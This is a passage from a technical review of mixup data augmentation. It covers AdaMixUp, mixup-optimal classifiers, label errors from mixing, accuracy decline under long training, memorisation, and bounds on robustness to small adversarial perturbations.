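AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all eight datasets, while mixup with its default α did worse than ordinary training on four of them. Guo and colleagues attributed much of the potential harm from a badly chosen α to manifold intrusion.

The results are weaker evidence about intrusion than they look. AdaMixUp also trains on real images alongside the mixtures, which could help by itself. When Guo and colleagues removed the discriminator, the error on CIFAR-10 was 3.83%, still below mixup's 4.24%. More than half of the improvement over mixup therefore did not depend on detecting intrusions. On CIFAR-100, removing the discriminator raised the error to 24.75%, but the full method beat mixup by only 0.17 points. The CIFAR-10 errors for ordinary training and mixup are also identical to those in the ablation by Zhang and colleagues. If Guo and colleagues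 reused those figures, differences between the two groups' code could explain part of AdaMixUp's improvement.

The generator also learned surprising weights. On seven of the eight datasets, the average range started between 0.48 and 0.52 and was less than 0.04 wide, so AdaMixUp used almost nothing but even blends. On SVHN, it kept about 92% of one image. Even blends are the easiest to recognise as blends, so the intrusion loss favours them. But ordinary mixup also produces mostly even blends when α is large, which is where Thulasidasan and colleagues expected more intrusion. The discriminator checks whether an image looks mixed, which is only a rough guide to whether its label is wrong. For example, a blend of two cats that looks like a real cat is harmless, but it still raises the loss.

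Mixing more images reduced the error on CIFAR-10 further, to 3.25% with three images and 3.21% with four. The third image usually had only a small weight in the mixture. Mixing in the network's last hidden layer raised the error to 4.94%, and the discriminator had much more trouble telling mixtures from real examples. This seems to be a problem with AdaMixUp rather than with mixing in hidden layers. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), Manifold Mixup, a simpler method that mixes in a randomly chosen layer, does at least as well as mixup and AdaMixUp.

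### The best possible response to mixed labels

Guo and colleagues showed that mixed labels can conflict with real ones, but did not show how this conflict affects a trained classifier. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the output that minimises the mixup loss at any given point.

Take a point x and a small ball of radius ε around it. Mixtures land in the ball from every segment that passes through it, and their labels may disagree. If the classifier gives a single output throughout the ball, the output with the lowest cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) is the average of those labels:

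h_ε(x) = E[ ỹ | ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

The mixup-optimal classifier is the limit of this average as ε shrinks to zero. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that no continuous classifier has a lower mixup loss.

Baena and colleagues' one-dimensional solution contained a similar average, but it weighted every segment equally. The new formula holds in any number of dimensions and weights each segment by how likely mixup is to place a mixture in the ball.

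The optimal output can jump between nearby points. Suppose one class has points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and another has points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The segment joining each class's two points passes through the origin, so the best output there gives each class half. Just above or below the origin, only the first class's segment remains, so the best output is entirely the first class.

A similar jump lets a classifier label the training examples correctly. Mixup sometimes pairs an example with itself, and the resulting mixture is the example itself with its correct label. Any other pair has zero probability of landing exactly there, because λ varies continuously. As the radius ε around the example shrinks to zero, only the correct label remains. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore proved that a classifier that can change its output arbitrarily fast always fits a finite training set. Real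 networks change their output gradually, so they can fail where the mixtures around an example have the wrong label. We can interpret ε as the smallest distance over which the network can change its answer.

### Three points on a line

The smallest example of this failure has three training points on a line, at positions 0, 1 and 2, labelled red, blue and red. The blue point is halfway between the two red ones.

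The arithmetic is simplest when λ is always one half, the limit of very large α. Mixup chooses each member of a pair at random, so there are nine equally likely ordered pairs:

| Pair | Number of ordered pairs | Position of the mixture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 0 | 1 | 0 | red |
| 2 with 2 | 1 | 2 | red |
| 0 with 1 | 2 | 0.5 | half red, half blue |
| 1 with 2 | 2 | 1.5 | half red, half blue |
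| 0 with 2 | 2 | 1 | red |
| 1 with 1 | 1 | 1 | blue |

Three pairs land on position 1. Two have a red label and one has a blue label, so the best output there gives red a probability of 2/3. The real training point at that position is blue, so a classifier that perfectly minimises the loss misclassifies it.

For finite α, the red mixtures spread out around position 1 instead of landing on it. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any fixed ε, a large enough α still produces the wrong answer. They then trained a small network with 512 hidden units on the three points. The table compares its output with the averaging formula for ε = 0.1, chosen only for illustration.

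| α | Network's probability of red at position 1 | Formula with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.603 | 0.54 |
| 128 | 0.650 | 0.64 |

The network classified the blue point correctly at α = 1 and wrongly at α = 32 and 128, where its output approached the limit of 2/3. In every case, it gave each outer point a probability of at least 97.9% of being red. At α = 1, only a tenth of the mixtures of the outer points fall within 0.1 of position 1, so mixtures of the blue point with itself outweigh them.

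Longer lines fail at milder settings. With ten points in alternating classes, training at α = 1 already left some of the original points misclassified. Each point's chance of a pairing with itself falls from one in nine to one in a hundred, while 40 of the 100 ordered pairs pass over a point near the middle. (A network with ordinary training didn't fit this line perfectly either, so part of the error may come from the network.)

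Local mixing solves the three-point problem. If each point mixes only with the points next to it, as in Baena and colleagues' solution with K = 1, the two red points never mix with each other, and the only mixture at position 1 has the correct label. The proof therefore supports the reasoning behind local mixing, at least for data where long segments often pass over examples of another class.

### Why image classifiers escape this failure

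Chidambaram and colleagues also gave a condition that rules out the failure. The condition is that no training example lies on the line segment between two others if either of them belongs to a different class from it. They proved that on any finite dataset meeting this no-collinearity condition, the mixup-optimal classifier gives every training example its correct label with full confidence and is continuous at those examples.

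Most datasets whose points lie on a line break the condition, but three colour images would lie on one line only by coincidence. In practice, whether a conflict matters depends on how close the mixtures come to conflicting examples and how steeply the network's output can change. If the output can change by at most L per unit of distance, a conflict is a problem only at distances much smaller than 1/L.

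Chidambaram and colleagues checked this on real data by training ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used values of α up to 1,024, where nearly every mixture is an even blend. Accuracy on the original training images stayed within 1% of ordinary training, even though the network almost never saw those images unmixed. On average, only about one image per pass through the data is paired with itself.

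Chidambaram and colleagues proved that if six or more points come from a continuous distribution, their midpoints determine the original points with probability 1. The theorem does not explain why a network finds the right labels so quickly, and they left that question open.

Chidambaram and colleagues also measured the shortest distance between a mixture and a training image from a class other than the two mixed, using a fifth of each dataset and near-even blends. It was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. The distances to test images were slightly larger. They argued that a deep network's output can change completely over such distances. The existence of adversarial examples makes this plausible.

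The true minimum distance is probably smaller than the measured one, because the full datasets contain more images and many more possible pairs. The search also ignored conflicts with the two mixed classes themselves, such as a half-cat, half-dog blend that lands near a real dog. But the training accuracy is direct evidence that contradictions did not stop the networks from fitting the data.

A network can fit its training images and still classify new ones poorly. In experiments by Greenewald and colleagues, mixup at α = 100 lost all of its advantage over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 test images. Strong mixing can do harm, but Chidambaram and colleagues' results are evidence against Guo and colleagues' explanation that the harm comes from mixed examples conflicting with real ones. A blend of "1" and "5" may look like an "8" to a person and still be far enough from every real 8 for a network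 to tell them apart.

This also helps explain why Local Mixup helped much more on spirals than on images, because image data seems to contain few contradictions that matter.

### Linear models, where mixing changes little

Mixup makes no difference to some of the simplest models. Chidambaram and colleagues considered a linear classifier on random Gaussian data with far more dimensions than examples. With 100 examples, their result requires about 4,700 dimensions. Mixup and ordinary training then produce the same boundary with at least 98% probability.

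Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, proved a similar result for linear models with a squared-error loss. Let rᵢ be the model's error on example i, meaning the label minus the prediction. Because the model is linear, its error on a mixture is simply λrᵢ + (1 − λ)rⱼ. Squaring this and averaging over all pairs and weights gives

R_mixup = (1 − 2c) · R_ordinary + 2c · r̄²

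where each R is an average squared error, r̄ is the average of the errors rᵢ, and c is the average of λ(1 − λ), which is 1/6 at α = 1. If the model has an intercept (a constant term), ordinary training already makes r̄ zero. The same model therefore minimises both losses, whatever the value of α.

This equivalence does not hold for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. Hanselle and colleagues give an example with eight data points, four at position −1 and four at position 1. One of the four points at −1 has label 1, as do three of the four at position 1. Ordinary training finds the logistic curve that matches these proportions exactly, with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Its intercept is 0 and its slope is log 3, or about 1.10.

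Mixing points from opposite sides at α = 1 spreads the mixtures evenly between −1 and 1. Their average label at position u follows the straight line 1/2 + u/4. The logistic curve meets this line at both ends and in the middle, but lies above it on the right and below it on the left. Mixup pulls the curve towards the line, which lowers its slope, so the ordinary optimum cannot be a mixup optimum.

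The effect is tiny here. The new optimal slope is about 1.09, which lowers the probability at position 1 from 75% to about 74.8%. The boundary stays at zero by symmetry, so no prediction changes class. Mixing only nearest neighbours would leave even the probabilities unchanged, because every point has neighbours at its own position.

Another of their examples shows a larger change. Three points at −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 1, 0 and 1, the same arrangement as the red and blue points, and the model predicts b + wx² with a squared-error loss. Ordinary training fits all three perfectly with b = 0 and w = 1. The best fit under mixup at α = 1 has b = 17/48, so the prediction at the middle point rises from 0 to about 0.35. With a cut-off at one half, the model would still classify the point correctly, so mild mixing weakens the correct answer without reversing it, as with the three-point network.

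### Finding the best boundary with fewer examples

Mixed labels can also be useful because they fill the gap between classes, where ordinary training imposes almost no constraint. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a small network on "two moons", a dataset of two interlocking half-circles of points. Ordinary training produced a nearly straight boundary between the half-circles, while Mixup produced one that curved between them.

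*Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (Oh and Yun, 2023) proves this advantage in a theorem about how many examples each method needs. The data come from two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. Both have covariance matrix Σ/κ, so a larger κ makes the clouds tighter and easier to separate. The model is a logistic regression without an intercept.

The best possible boundary is at right angles to the direction Σ⁻¹μ. This direction usually differs from μ, the direction between the centres, because the clouds are wider in some directions than in others. With unlimited data, ordinary training and mixup both find Σ⁻¹μ.

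With limited data, the two methods behave differently. Oh and Yun proved that the number of examples ordinary training needs to find the best boundary grows exponentially with κ. With fewer examples, some straight boundary almost certainly separates the training data perfectly, and gradient descent moves towards the one with the widest margin. When the clouds are tight, that boundary depends mainly on the centres, so its direction is close to μ. Oh and Yun use the term "curse of separability" for the fact that the best boundary is harder to find when the data are easier to separate.

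The number of examples mixup needs grows only with κ². Pairs from opposite clouds produce mixtures near the boundary, which help to locate it. Mixed labels also stop the model from becoming ever more confident, because any confident answer on a mixture labelled one half has a high loss, whichever class it favours. The size of the best weights therefore stays bounded under mixup, whereas it grows in proportion to κ under ordinary training.

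The theorem is about the angle between boundaries, and the gain in accuracy can be much smaller. Under Oh and Yun's scaling, a classifier that uses the direction μ misclassifies at most Φ(−√κ) of new examples, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At κ = 10 that is less than 0.1%. So the exponential gap between the two methods applies to data on which both make very few mistakes. The proof also requires linear models, two symmetric clouds and enough examples for the optimum to be unique, conditions far from those of a deep network trained on photographs.

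The advantage would probably disappear if each example were mixed only with its nearest neighbours. When the clouds are tight, those neighbours all belong to the example's own cloud, so the theorem supports Greenewald and colleagues' explanation of why neighbour mixing is weak, at least for well-separated classes.

CutMix, a popular variant of mixup, pastes a patch of one image into another instead of averaging the two. Oh and Yun proved that methods of this kind need even fewer examples to settle on a boundary, but that boundary can be wrong. For tight clouds, the resulting direction depends only on μ, not on the shape of the clouds. They noted that this does not contradict CutMix's success on real images, where the distortion may be small or even helpful.

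### Learning rare features

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, questioned whether the linear-label rule explains mixup's success. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights for the images and the labels. In one version, they drew the two weights independently, between 0.5 and 1. In another, they mixed every pair of images at 0.7 to 0.3 and their labels at 0.8 to 0.2. In a third, the main image's label received less weight as the image received more. Every version clearly outperformed ordinary training, and some matched or beat standard mixup.

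So mixup can improve accuracy even when the label does not exactly match the mixture. This weakens the claim that mixup helps by making a classifier's predictions change steadily between examples. The result still fits the earlier finding that averaging labels helps on CIFAR-10, since every version averaged them.

Zou and colleagues proposed that mixup helps networks learn rare features, such as a black coat in a set of photographs where most cows are brown. In their mathematical model, each example consists of several patches. One patch contains either a common feature of the example's class or, with a small probability ρ, a rare one. The other patches contain random noise and faint traces of the common features of both classes.

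Under ordinary training, a simple two-layer network learns the common features quickly. It sees so few examples with rare features that it memorises the noise in them before it learns the features. The memorised noise doesn't help on new data, so faint traces of the common features mislead the network on nearly half of the new examples with rare features. Zou and colleagues proved that the test error stays above ρ/2.01, where ρ is the share of examples with rare features.

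Mixup combines rare and common features of the same class in one input. Sometimes both are in the same patch, as λv + (1 − λ)v′, where v is the common feature and v′ the rare one. A part of the network that already responds to v then receives a gradient that also strengthens its response to v′. Learning the common feature therefore speeds up learning the rare one, and the network reaches almost zero test error.

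The assumptions are far from ordinary practice. The network squares its internal signals, the mixing weight is fixed, and the number of dimensions per patch grows faster than n⁶ for n training examples. If that bound is taken literally, a thousand examples would need more than 10¹⁸ dimensions. The rare features must also be very rare, with ρ proportional to n^(−3/4). If the constant is 1, about ten of 10,000 examples would have rare features, and ordinary training would have an error of about 0.05%. The theorem describes a mechanism that could operate in real networks, but it does not show how much of mixup's gain on CIFAR-10 comes from that mechanism.

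Whether local mixing would keep this benefit depends on how one measures distance. In the model, noise dominates the distance between examples, so an example's nearest neighbours are almost a random selection, and most contain common features. With a measure that reflected the features, a black cow's nearest neighbours would be other black cows. Mixing them would rarely combine common and rare features, so a better measure of distance could remove the benefit.

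The guarantee of near-zero error also applies only at some point during training, not necessarily at the end. Zou and colleagues concluded that most of mixup's benefit comes early in training, and found that switching it off partway through gave similar or lower test error than using it throughout.

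## Label errors from mixing and the harm of long training

Image networks usually fit their training images despite contradictory mixtures, but a mixed label can be wrong without contradicting any real example. *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies how often this happens and reports that networks trained with mixup for long enough get worse on new images. It attributes the decline to these incorrect labels, though its experiments support that explanation less firmly than they establish the decline itself.

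### When a mixed label is wrong

Suppose every possible input x has a true probability fⱼ(x) of belonging to each class j. This is a strong assumption, because it gives a correct label even to a cat with a faint dog laid over it. For a mixture x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′, mixup sets the probability of class j to λfⱼ(x) + (1 − λ)fⱼ(x′), while the true probability is fⱼ(x̃). The two agree at every weight only if fⱼ is linear between the two examples. Liu and colleagues turned the difference into a lower bound:

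P(wrong label) ≥ ½ · maxⱼ | fⱼ(x̃) − [λfⱼ(x) + (1 − λ)fⱼ(x′)] |

In the published theorem, Liu and colleagues swap the two weights inside the square brackets, which conflicts with their definition of the mixture. As printed, the bound would imply errors even for a linear label function, where mixup makes none.

Whether the bound holds also depends on what counts as a wrong label. Liu and colleagues compare the most probable class under mixup with the true most probable class, and the bound can fail for that comparison. If a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is certainly a cat, the most probable class is "cat" in both cases and the chance of error is zero, but the lower bound is 0.15. The bound does hold if each label is drawn at random from its distribution, so that mixup's label is "dog" 30% of the time. This definition suits training with cross-entropy, because the loss on a 70–30 label equals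 the average loss over such draws.

Under this reading, a blend that belongs to neither of its two classes always gets a wrong label, as in manifold intrusion. A blend that belongs to one of them gets a wrong label with probability equal to the other image's weight. Suppose the heavier image always determines the true class. With ten equally common classes and α = 1, 90% of random pairs contain two different classes and the lighter image has an average weight of one quarter, so 22.5% of the drawn labels are wrong.

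An ablation by Zhang and colleagues suggests that averaged labels can help over a training run of normal length, despite this high rate of label error. Giving each mixture the label of its heavier image would remove all of these errors, but it made mixup less accurate on CIFAR-10.

Wrong labels do more damage in complementary-label learning, where each label names a class the image does not belong to. Mixing an image labelled "not a cat" with an image of a cat can make that label false. In *Intra-Cluster Mixup* (2025), removing such errors raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7%.

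### How the error grows with distance

The effect of distance is easiest to see in regression, where the model predicts a number. Let the true function be f(x) = x². The mixed label minus the true value is

λx² + (1 − λ)x′² − (λx + (1 − λ)x′)² = λ(1 − λ)(x − x′)²

If the true function is x², an even blend of examples at −1 and 1 lies at 0, where the true value is 0, but its label is 1. An even blend of examples at 0.9 and 1.1 lies at 1, where the true value is 1, and its label is 1.01. Reducing the distance between the examples from 2 to 0.2 therefore makes the label error a hundred times smaller.

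The errors for x² are never negative, so training on more pairs does not cancel them out. Liu and colleagues gave a similar result for any function that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The error for such a function is at least (ρ/2)λ(1 − λ)‖x − x′‖², where ρ measures the curvature and equals 2 for x².

For x², the error also equals the product of the mixture's distances to the two examples. The midpoint of the close pair is 0.1 from each example, so its label is almost correct but adds little to what the examples already show. The midpoint of the distant pair is a full unit from each, where the model has more to learn but the label is less reliable. Reducing the distant pair's error to 0.01 would take about 99.75% of the weight on one example, which would leave the mixture 0.005 from it. Similarity Kernel Mixup makes a similar compromise by mixing close pairs evenly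 and distant pairs unevenly.

This calculation carries over only partly to classification, because the true label can change abruptly. Mixing a cat and a dog that lie just either side of a sharp class boundary gives a label as wrong as mixing a distant pair would. Local mixing avoids most of these errors because near neighbours more often share a class, but this also removes much of the label averaging.

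### Clean pattern first, noise later

Liu and colleagues proposed that a network first learns the correct pattern in the mixtures and later fits the errors in their labels. They analysed a regression model in which training changes only the weights θ on fixed features of the input. They also assumed more mixtures than weights, which is reasonable for mixup because the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

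Let θ* be the weights that best fit the true values at the mixtures, and let θₙ be the shift that the label errors add to the final solution. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights in each independent direction follow

θₜ − θ* = e^(−ημt) · (θ₀ − θ*) + (1 − e^(−ημt)) · θₙ

Here t is the training time, η is the learning rate, and μ measures how strongly the features vary in that direction. The first term is the remaining distance to the clean solution, which shrinks towards zero. The second term is the effect of the label errors, which starts at zero and grows to θₙ.

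For example, suppose a weight starts at 0, its clean value is 1, and the label errors shift its final value by 0.2. The weight rises towards 1.2 and passes 1 on the way, so its error falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs towards 0.2. Stopping training when the weight reaches 1 would leave no error. If the shift is −0.2, the weight rises only towards 0.8, and its error falls steadily towards 0.2. The formula therefore allows a U-shaped error curve but does not guarantee one.

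Liu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the test error, with one part that falls during training and another that rises. A U-shaped bound does not prove that the error is U-shaped, because the error can lie anywhere below the bound.

A small simulation by Liu and colleagues supports the mechanism better. They generated 20 training examples with a random network and trained only the last layer of a second network on them. Under mixup, the test loss fell and then rose. It rose earlier when λ was fixed at one half, which gives the largest label errors for a given pair. Under ordinary training the loss levelled off, though mixup still did better overall.

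This does not prove that the same thing happens in an image classifier, because a deep network changes its features during training and cross-entropy behaves differently from squared error. Liu and colleagues chose regression because classification is hard to analyse directly, and they acknowledged that the regression analysis may not fully explain the classification results.

### The U-shaped curves

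The evidence for classifiers comes from very long training runs. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They repeated each run length ten times and did not use the random crops and flips that are standard for these images. With mixup, test accuracy on the full dataset began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, which did not happen with ordinary training.

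The training loss continued to improve while test accuracy fell, so the problem was not a failure to optimise. (With ten classes and α = 1, mixup's loss cannot go below 0.45, because even a perfect prediction of a mixed label leaves some uncertainty.)

ResNet-34 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100 over 1,600 epochs, as did ResNet-18 on SVHN over 1,000. The contrast with ordinary training was weaker on SVHN, where ordinary training also got worse on the full dataset but not on a 30% subset.

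The decline started earlier on smaller datasets and later with crops and flips. Liu and colleagues still found U-shaped curves when they used crops and flips on 10% subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training for up to 7,000 epochs. Training for 7,000 epochs on a 10% subset processes as many images as 700 epochs on the full dataset, so these experiments do not show that the decline occurs in a typical run of about 200 epochs on the full dataset with crops and flips.

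Training on real images alongside the mixtures did not prevent the decline either. Giving the mixtures a small weight in the loss only delayed it.

Long training also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer sets of test images for the same classes. But accuracy kept improving on test images with strong random noise added, so a network can become more tolerant of random noise while becoming less accurate on clean images.

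### What mixup-trained networks memorise

If the decline comes from fitting wrong labels, networks trained with mixup must still be able to memorise. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured this ability directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They also gave every training image a random label, and trained a single extra layer to predict it from the network's final internal representation. The random labels affected only this layer, so it could predict them only if the representation kept details that identified individual images.

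Becker and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 possible random labels. They mixed the images, class labels and random labels together, and measured accuracy on the unmixed training images. Stronger mixup lowered the accuracy on random labels, but substantial memorisation remained even at α = 10, where most blends are fairly even.

This result fits Liu and colleagues' account but does not confirm it, because remembering an image is different from learning a wrong label for it. Memorisation can also be useful. When Becker and colleagues suppressed it directly, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. They suggested that memorising individual images helps when a dataset has too few examples to show what a class looks like.

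Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show more directly that mixup does not stop a network from learning errors. In *SelectMix*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained for 200 epochs. Without mixup, test accuracy peaked at 82.99% and averaged 64.94% over the last ten epochs. With mixup, it peaked at 84.37% and averaged 69.53% over the last ten. Mixup therefore reduced the drop in accuracy from 18 points to 15. With 20% of the labels changed, mixup was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell slightly further from its peak, by 4.6 points compared with 3.8 without mixup. The errors were in the labels before mixing, so these experiments do not measure the harm from errors that mixing creates.

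### Switching mixup off

The obvious remedy is to stop mixing before accuracy begins to decline. Liu, Wang and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN by switching from mixup to ordinary training partway through. They lost some of mixup's benefit when they switched too early, and some of the damage remained when they switched too late.

The remedy predates this explanation. He, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 with mixup for 400 epochs and then on ordinary images for 50, which lowered the test loss. They attributed the improvement to removing the difference between blended training images and clean test images. Their explanation would hold even if the mixed labels were correct.

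Late mixing can also do harm in much shorter runs. Yu, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Mixup Without Hesitation*, compared four schedules on CIFAR-100, each lasting 100 epochs:

| When mixup was on | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 74.20 |
| Throughout | 75.25 |
| First half only | 75.87 |
| Second half only | 72.50 |

Yu and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.21% to 76.77% by switching mixup off for the last tenth of training. Zou and colleagues tested stopping mixup early on four CIFAR-10 networks, and all four did better when mixup stopped at epoch 150 of 200 than when it was used throughout.

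Adding ordinary training after a complete mixup run is less reliable. When Yu and colleagues added 25 ordinary epochs to a 200-epoch run, accuracy fell from 95.46% to 95.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.73% to 60.21% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 drop is small enough to be chance. They suspected overfitting and recommended phasing mixup out gradually within the planned training time.

Mixing examples at the very beginning of training may also lower accuracy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, left mixup out of the first 15 of 500 epochs on CIFAR-100 and raised accuracy from 79.87% to 80.18%, averaged over 11 runs. Pausing it for 20 epochs from epoch 400 made no difference, but they did not test stopping it permanently at that point.

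Stopping early would help if the network were fitting wrong labels, if blended images differed too much from real ones, or if mixup had already taught the network the rare features described by Zou and colleagues, so its success does not show what causes the decline. A better test would vary the label errors while keeping the training time and the blended images the same. The analysis by Liu, Wang and colleagues implies that mixing only near neighbours should delay or reduce the decline, at least where labels change smoothly, but they tested only random pairs.

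## Why good behaviour between training examples leaves small perturbations uncovered

Mixup controls a classifier's output on mixtures of training examples, but an attacker can choose any point close to an image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help Robustness and Generalization?*, still gave a serious theoretical argument that mixup should help against small attacks. They proved that for some models the mixup loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss under attack. However, the bound covers only attacks up to a certain size, which can be close to zero.

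### The penalty hidden in the mixup loss

The proof starts by rewriting mixup so that it no longer mixes labels. A 70–30 label has the same average loss as a single label drawn at random with those odds, so each blend that draws "cat" is simply a cat image moved part of the way towards another image. Over all pairs, mixup is therefore equivalent to keeping each example's own label yᵢ and moving its input xᵢ towards a random training input r:

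xᵢ + (1 − λ)(r − xᵢ)

Here λ comes from the distribution Beta(α + 1, α), which favours the original example. At α = 1, the average move is a third of the way to r.

A Taylor expansion then estimates the loss after each move from the slope and curvature of the output at the original example. Take a model with two classes and the logistic loss. Let f(x) be its score and pᵢ the probability of class 1 that it gives example i, whose correct label yᵢ is 0 or 1. If the inputs average to zero and α = 1, the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus the averages of three terms:

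- (1/3) · (yᵢ − pᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀxᵢ
- (1/12) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ(Σ + xᵢxᵢᵀ)∇f(xᵢ)
- a term that depends on the curvature of f

∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. In a linear model without an intercept, ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀxᵢ is the score itself, so the first term penalises large scores. The second term penalises steep gradients, which most attacks exploit. The curvature term is zero for linear models and zero almost everywhere for ReLU networks, a common type whose output consists of linear pieces.

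The approximation works well in the cases tested, although a Taylor expansion is reliable only for small moves and a third of the way to another image is not small. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small network on the "two moons" data, once with the true mixup loss and once with the approximation, and the two losses stayed close throughout training. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, found the same for a small image network on CIFAR-10 using a similar expansion, but they left out the curvature term because it made training unstable.

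### A bound on the loss under attack

The same kind of expansion shows how much an attack can raise the loss. If the attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most η, the worst move raises the logistic loss by approximately

η · |pᵢ − yᵢ| · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ + (η²/2) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

These two terms resemble the first two mixup terms. The difference is that the attack terms contain the full length of the gradient, while the first mixup term contains only the part of the gradient that points along the example xᵢ. The cosine of the angle between the two converts one into the other. Let R be the smallest absolute value of this cosine over all training examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under attack for

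η = E[1 − λ] · R · (length of the shortest training example)

where E[1 − λ] is the average size of the move, or 1/3 at α = 1. An attacker limited to changing each of d pixel values by at most η/√d also stays within this distance, so the bound covers max-norm attacks of that size too.

The theorem applies to two classes and the logistic loss. The model must be linear or a fully connected ReLU network without constant terms, and it must classify every training example correctly. These conditions are fairly mild for a theorem of this kind. R matters more, because it depends on the trained model and the proof doesn't rule out a tiny value.

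Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured R for a small network trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions. R rose from about 0.00002 before training to 0.061 afterwards. At α = 1, the bound would then cover attacks of up to 2% of the length of the shortest training example. This limit is pessimistic because it uses the smallest cosine. A version of the theorem gives each example its own limit. Several examples had cosines above 0.8, which would raise their limits to more than a quarter of that length.

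Images are a harder case. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of the brightness range. For an image of typical contrast, covering the usual max-norm limit of 8/255 at α = 1 would require a cosine of about 0.4 between the network's gradient and the image. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A trained network's gradient is not random, but it would have to align strongly with every image for the theorem to cover standard attacks.

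An upper bound is also useful only if it is low. With two equally common classes and α = 1, the mixup loss cannot fall below 0.25. A misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least 0.69. So even if the approximations were exact and training were perfect, attacks within the limit could succeed on up to 36% of the training examples without violating the bound.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues concluded that mixup alone can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, but left open whether combining it with adversarial training would protect against PGD.

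### Mixup as shrinking plus noise

Carratino and colleagues rewrote mixup in a form that makes its limits easier to see. They treated each mixture as a distorted copy of whichever example has more weight in it. At α = 1, the heavier example has an average weight of 0.75. Mixup is then exactly equivalent to two operations. The first shrinks every input and label a quarter of the way towards the average of the training set. With ten equally common classes, this turns a label of 1 for "cat" into 0.775 and each 0 into 0.025. The second adds random noise with an average of zero to both the input and the label.

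The noise is different from the Gaussian cloud in the vicinal method of Chapelle and colleagues, which is equally wide in every direction. With x̄ as the average input, the covariance of mixup's input noise at α = 1 is

(1/48) · (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ + (1/12) · Σ

Averaged over the training set, the noise mixup adds in any direction has a standard deviation about 32% of the data's in that direction. Mixup therefore adds a lot of noise in directions where the training images differ a lot, and almost none in directions where they are nearly the same.

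This noise also produces a gradient penalty, which pulls the gradient towards the slope of a linear model fitted to the data, rather than towards zero, because the noise in the labels is correlated with the noise in the inputs. The penalty weakens when the model is very confident. Shrinking the labels discourages such confidence, and Carratino and colleagues suggested that this is why mixing only the inputs works less well.

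### Steep slopes that cost almost nothing

Suppose the inputs have two features, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The main part of the gradient penalty is then proportional to the sum of each feature's squared slope times its variance. A slope of 10 along the second feature adds only 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 to this sum, but an attacker who moves that feature by 0.1 changes the output by 1. The same slope along the first feature would add 100.

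The other parts of the penalty don't close this gap, because they depend on the examples' distance from the average, which is only about 0.01 along the second feature. Mixup varies that feature by about 0.003, so the attacker's step is about thirty times larger than a typical variation in training. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions would put a penalty of 1 on the same slope, a hundred times as much.

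Mixup can even favour the steep slope. Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled 1 and 0, and the second feature is always 0.01 for class 1 and −0.01 for class 0. The first feature is 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. The variances are still 1 and 0.0001. The model

f(x) = 0.5 + 50x₂

gives every training example its correct label and every mixture its correct mixed label. With a squared-error loss, its mixup loss is exactly zero, so no model can do better. It follows the linear-label rule perfectly, between neighbours and between distant pairs. But moving the second feature by slightly more than 0.01 changes its answer on any example.

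A classifier that used only the sign of the first feature would be right 95% of the time, and no perturbation smaller than 1 could change its answer. Mixup, like ordinary training, would not select this classifier, because it makes mistakes on the training set. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.1 would select it, because those perturbations would make the second feature useless.

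Weighting by variance probably also helps mixup's accuracy. Zhang, Deng and colleagues bounded the gap between training and test loss for linear models under mixup's penalty. The bound grows with the square root of the number of directions in which the data vary. The matching bound for ridge regression, which penalises all directions equally, grows with the square root of the total number of dimensions. If CIFAR-10 images varied in only 100 of their 3,072 dimensions, mixup's bound would be about 5.5 times smaller. But no mixture would leave those 100 dimensions, so the slope in the remaining 2,972 would have no effect on the mixup loss, and an attacker could perturb images in any of them.

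### How few directions neighbours cover

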